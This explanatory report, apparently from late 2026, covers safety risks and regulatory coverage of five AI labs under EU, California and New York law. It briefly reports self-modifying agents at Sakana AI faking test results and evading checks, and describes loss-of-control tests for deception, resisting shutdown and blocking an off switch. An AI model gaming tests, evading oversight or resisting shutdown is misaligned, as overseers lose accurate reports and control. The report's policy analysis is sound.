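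A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it, restrict it or cut off a user. Liquid AI gives up much of this control when it releases a model's weights, since people can keep their copies whatever the company does later. It also can't see what people do with a model that runs offline, and it advertises this privacy. If a business can fine-tune a model on a single graphics processor, someone who wants to remove the model's refusals can too.

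The danger is limited for now because Liquid AI's models are small. Moonshot's K3, whose weights are also public, is far more capable, so the risk comes more from open weights and capability than from Liquid AI's layers. Open weights also let outside researchers look for flaws more thoroughly than they can with Mercury 3 or Claude.

Inception's agents made its Mercury 3 model 16% faster, and Sakana AI's self-modifying agents have faked test results and evaded checks. In both kinds of work, the immediate danger is that a system's changes pass its tests for the wrong reasons. Sakana AI wants self-improvement to work on "national, rather than hyperscale, compute budgets" and eventually become a public good. If it succeeds, many more groups could do such work, and outsiders could no longer track it by watching a few enormous data centres. The strongest evidence of AI speeding up AI research still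 comes from Anthropic, so the risk would exist even without these startups.

### A comparison by design

| Design | Better than an ordinary language model | Worse | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA planner (AMI Labs) | People can read and change its goals and guardrails | Reasoning is in numbers; search favours plans with prediction errors | Whether remedies tested in simulation work on capable robots |
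| Generative world model (World Labs) | People can watch its predictions; robots can make mistakes in simulation | Realistic output can hide physical errors | How often robots trained this way fail in the real world |
| Hybrid on a device (Liquid AI) | Personal data can stay with the user | The developer cannot recall it or see misuse | How well every safety method works on the new layers |
| Diffusion language model (Inception) | Speed leaves more time to check an answer | Existing safety training may protect it less | Whether its written reasoning led to its answer |
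| Merging and self-modification (Sakana AI) | Fugu-Ultra's plans are in readable text | A search for high scores can discard safety training or exploit the test | Whether self-improvement works on small budgets |

No design in the table is clearly safer overall. AMI Labs' approach has the most to gain from further work, because its central claim is easy to test. The company could give a planner a guardrail, let it search ten and then a hundred times longer, and count how often the real outcome breaks the guardrail. If the count stayed near zero even in unfamiliar surroundings, LeCun would have good evidence of an advantage over language models. If it rose with the length of the search, greater planning ability would be making the system less safe.

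## Do safety frameworks and AI laws cover these labs?

The EU's basic rules for general-purpose AI models cover Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B and very probably cover World Labs' Atlas and Inception's Mercury 3. The EU, California and New York apply their stricter rules only to the largest models, and none of the five companies has published evidence of training a model that large. AMI Labs is the hardest to classify because the EU's main test is whether a model can generate language, images or video.

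### The EU's two compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the products that companies build on them. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* describes such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act's definition does not mention language. The Act exempts models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release.

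Those words are hard to apply, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb, which is not legally binding. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission's draft had set the threshold at 10^22. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a model above the threshold may fall outside the definition if it lacks generality, and that a model below it may still qualify.

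The developer of a general-purpose model must document its training, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU also needs a representative there. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements, but must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary.

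Stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the presumption is wrong. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Developers of these models must run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

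These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The later deadline applies to Inception's first Mercury model but not to Mercury 3. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a package called the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but left the main duties for general-purpose models in place.

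### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", defined as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a foundation model by its broad training data, generality of output and adaptability to many tasks. A model can qualify without producing language, although its developer must publish a report listing the languages it supports.

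Any developer that trains a frontier model must publish this report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

This law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or acted without human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder. A warehouse robot crushing a worker because its planner mispredicted a movement would fall well outside this definition. But if the developer had lost control of a frontier model and even one person was injured as a result, it would have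 to report the incident.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses nearly the same definitions as California's law but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers must also register with the state and help pay for enforcement. The Act now identifies large developers by revenue, whereas an earlier version used compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The change favours companies like AMI Labs because, despite having a billion dollars, it has no products of its own to sell.

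No comparable federal law exists. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the three serious bills that were before Congress in early December 2026, SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

### Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B

By the 6ND estimate, the pretraining of LFM3-1.7B took

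6 × (1.7 × 10^9 parameters) × (22 × 10^12 tokens) ≈ 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The Commission appears to count compute the same way. PPC Land quotes an example from the guidelines in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the formula. Liquid AI also fine-tuned LFM3 on 1.75 trillion tokens, which adds about 8% to the compute, and then used an undisclosed amount of reinforcement learning.

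LFM3's training compute is therefore more than twice the EU's threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates text, so the EU's basic rules for general-purpose AI models cover it. Offering it for download counts as placing it on the market. Liquid AI uses its own licence, so it may not qualify for the open-source exemption. Its licence for LFM2 limited free commercial use to smaller companies, and the Commission doesn't allow such conditions under the exemption.

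Liquid AI used about 1/45 of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold to pretrain the model, and 1/450 of the American one. A model this small is unlikely to reach either. To reach the EU threshold, Liquid AI would have to train it on about 980 trillion tokens, more than 30 times LeCun's estimate of the public text on the internet.

### Atlas and Mercury 3

World Labs and Inception have not disclosed their training compute, but another example in the guidelines gives a sense of scale. A model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour. The costs below assume $2 per chip-hour.

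| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it applies | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU, general-purpose | 57,000 | $0.1 million |
| 10^25 | EU, systemic risk | 5.7 million | $11 million |
| 10^26 | California, New York | 57 million | $114 million |

World Labs pretrained Atlas from scratch, and Atlas can generate images from text. The company had raised over $1.2 billion, so it very probably spent at least $100,000 on computing. The EU's basic rules therefore very probably cover Atlas. It is unclear whether training Atlas took more than 10^25 FLOP.

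AMD's purchase of World Labs could change the startup's obligations under the American laws, which count the revenue of affiliates. World Labs could have trained a frontier model as an independent startup without becoming a "large" developer. But AMD's annual revenue runs to tens of billions of dollars, so as part of AMD it would face the full set of duties once it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

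Mercury 3 generates text and competes with commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the basic EU rules very probably cover it too. The $50 million Inception raised in 2025 would buy about 4 × 10^25 FLOP at the assumed price. That would exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold but not the American one, although Inception may have other funding or cheaper chips. Inception gave no safety test results in its announcement either, so outsiders cannot judge the risk directly.

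### A world model without text or pictures

AMI Labs has not released a model, so the EU's rules for general-purpose models do not yet apply to it. It is less clear whether they would cover a future JEPA that AMI sells to robot makers. The model would output latent representations or movements, so it would not meet the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models, however much compute its training took. At $2 per chip-hour, AMI could pay for 10^26 FLOP with about a ninth of the money it raised in March.

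The guidelines treat models with a defined task, such as weather modelling, as probably out of scope (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A planner for one kind of robot arm seems to fit that description. But a model that could control many machines in homes, factories and hospitals would perform a wide range of tasks in the ordinary sense of the phrase. Under the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, models with at least a billion parameters should also count as general if they were trained on a lot of data by self-supervision. V-JEPA 2 came close to meeting those criteria in 2025.

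Such a model's status in the EU is therefore unclear. The systemic-risk rules can apply only if it counts as a general-purpose model, since both the 10^25 presumption and the Commission's power to designate are limited to those models. California's definition fits a JEPA better because it covers outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments". A court would still have to decide whether a system that outputs only movements has "generality of output".

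### Sakana AI's merged and combined models

Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that only just reached 10^23 FLOP, that threshold is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Sakana AI used about 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP, over 7,000 times less, to search for a Japanese mathematics model by merging existing models. Merging therefore doesn't trigger these duties, even if the new model has abilities that none of the original models had.

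California's law counts the computing power used for the original training run as well as for any later changes, so a model merged from a frontier model could itself be a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the frontier-model threshold. Sakana AI would have a good argument that it does not qualify.

Fugu, which divides work among other companies' models, is also hard to classify. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google remain responsible for the models it calls. The basic version of Fugu only chooses between those models, so it hardly counts as a general-purpose model itself. Fugu-Ultra writes plans in words and might qualify. Neither version needs much training, so a threshold based on one model's training doesn't account for what developers gain by combining several.

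Sawara, the language model that Sakana AI plans to train from scratch, would be easier to classify. If it had 7 billion parameters, its training would pass 10^23 FLOP after about 2.4 trillion tokens, and the EU's basic rules would then apply if Sakana AI offered it in the EU.

In Japan, Sakana AI is subject to the country's 2025 law on promoting AI research and use, which took full effect that September. The law applies regardless of how much compute a model uses or whether it generates language, so it covers everything the company does. But it imposes few obligations. Companies must cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harm and issue guidance, but the law itself contains no fines.

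| Product | EU basic rules | EU systemic-risk rules | California, and New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Atlas | Probably covered | Unclear | Unclear, probably not |
| Mercury 3 | Probably covered | Unclear | Unclear, probably not |
| A latent world model on sale | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, and only above 10^26 FLOP |
| Sakana AI's merged mathematics model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
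| Fugu | Unclear | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

### Tests that a robot planner cannot take

Leading developers also have voluntary safety policies, which set out the dangerous abilities that should trigger extra precautions. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. Most tests for these abilities require a model that can read a question and write an answer or a computer command. A JEPA planner would score zero on nearly all of them, but that would not be evidence of how safe it is.

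A policy for robot planners could measure the same dangers differently.

| Danger | Usual test of a language model | Possible test of a robot planner |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Whether its answers help a novice with laboratory work | How much of a harmless laboratory procedure it completes without an expert |
| Cyberattacks | Whether it breaks into practice computer systems | Whether it gets past locks and barriers in a test building |
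| AI research | Whether it writes and runs useful experiments | No close equivalent |
| Loss of control | Whether it deceives its developers or resists shutdown | Whether its plans block an off switch or keep people away from it |

Deliberate misuse would need a separate test. An evaluator could give the planner a goal image of a dummy that has fallen down the stairs, then check whether the guardrails reject every plan that would produce that outcome.

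Accidents matter more for robots than for chatbots, and rare accidents take a lot of testing to rule out. If a robot completes n independent trials without breaking a guardrail, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 tasks therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At V-JEPA 2-AC's pace of nearly five minutes per object, one arm would need about 2,500 hours. Simulated trials would be faster, but their results would be only as reliable as the simulator.

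### What the five companies have published and signed

None of the five companies appears to have published a safety policy with capability thresholds. None signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that governments negotiated with developers in Seoul in 2024, or was on the Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. (AMI Labs did not yet exist on either date.)

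The White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" of September 2026 doesn't include these labs either. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories have to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). AMD, which owns World Labs, did not sign, so the agreement doesn't cover the startup through its parent company.

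The companies publish some information relevant to safety. Liquid AI releases weights and technical reports, which let outsiders run their own tests. Sakana AI has disclosed several cases in which its agents faked results or got around restrictions. World Labs released no model card with Atlas, and AMI Labs has presented LeCun's safety argument but has not yet offered a system to test it on. Fei-Fei Li has also influenced the law by co-leading the expert group on frontier models that California's governor convened. SB 53 endorses the group's principles in its opening section.

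### Whether small and unusual labs should be exempt

The case for exempting these companies is that their products are much less dangerous than the strongest language models. A 1.7-billion-parameter model or a generator of 3D rooms is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, and writing risk reports would take time from small research teams. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". LeCun has long argued that governments should regulate products, not research.

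Compute thresholds also have practical advantages. A developer can estimate its compute before training begins, but may discover a dangerous ability only afterwards. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update SB 53's definitions. It has to consider how early, simply and verifiably a company can tell whether the law covers it, which favours compute thresholds.

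But models with different designs can differ in ability even when trained with the same amount of compute. If the 7.8-fold compute gap that Wang and colleagues measured for one diffusion design held at larger scale, a diffusion model trained with 10^25 FLOP would be about as good as an autoregressive model trained with 1.3 × 10^24. The EU threshold would then be unfairly strict on Inception, while it hardly affects Sakana AI's model merging.

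Thresholds also become outdated as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^25 FLOP in two years and 10^24 in four. SB 53 acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

One alternative is to regulate companies by how much they spend. The July version of the FRONTIER bill counts spending on AI development regardless of how a company accounts for it (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Such a test could cover AMI Labs before it had any revenue, if Congress set the threshold low enough. According to the bill's official summary, the regulator could raise the thresholds, but covering more efficient systems would require lowering them.

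Another alternative is to test what models can do. The SAFE bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. Regulators would still need an inexpensive way to decide which companies to test. A sensible approach would keep compute as an automatic trigger and also let regulators designate unusual systems based on their abilities. The EU already has this power, but would have to extend it to models that do not generate language or pictures.

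### Product-safety law for robots and medical software

AMI Labs may come under product-safety law before any law on frontier models applies to it. Its partner Nabla hopes to build medical software, which the FDA can judge by whether it harms patients, regardless of the kind of network it uses.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers robots, applies from January 2027. It requires an outside assessment when a machine relies on self-evolving, machine-learned behaviour for a safety function, such as stopping before it hits someone. The Digital Omnibus amended both this regulation and the AI Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the Omnibus relaxed the AI Act's high-risk rules for some AI whose failure would not endanger health or safety. This might benefit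 a world model that only decides how to pack a box, but it should not benefit one that keeps a robot's arm away from people.

Product-safety law suits robots because it covers speed, force and emergency stops, which the laws on frontier models do not. But it assesses one product at a time. If twenty manufacturers used the same world model, a single error in its predictions could affect all their machines, and each manufacturer would have to find it separately. The EU created its rules for general-purpose models partly because so many products can depend on one model, but under the Commission's rule of thumb, those rules might not apply to such a world model.
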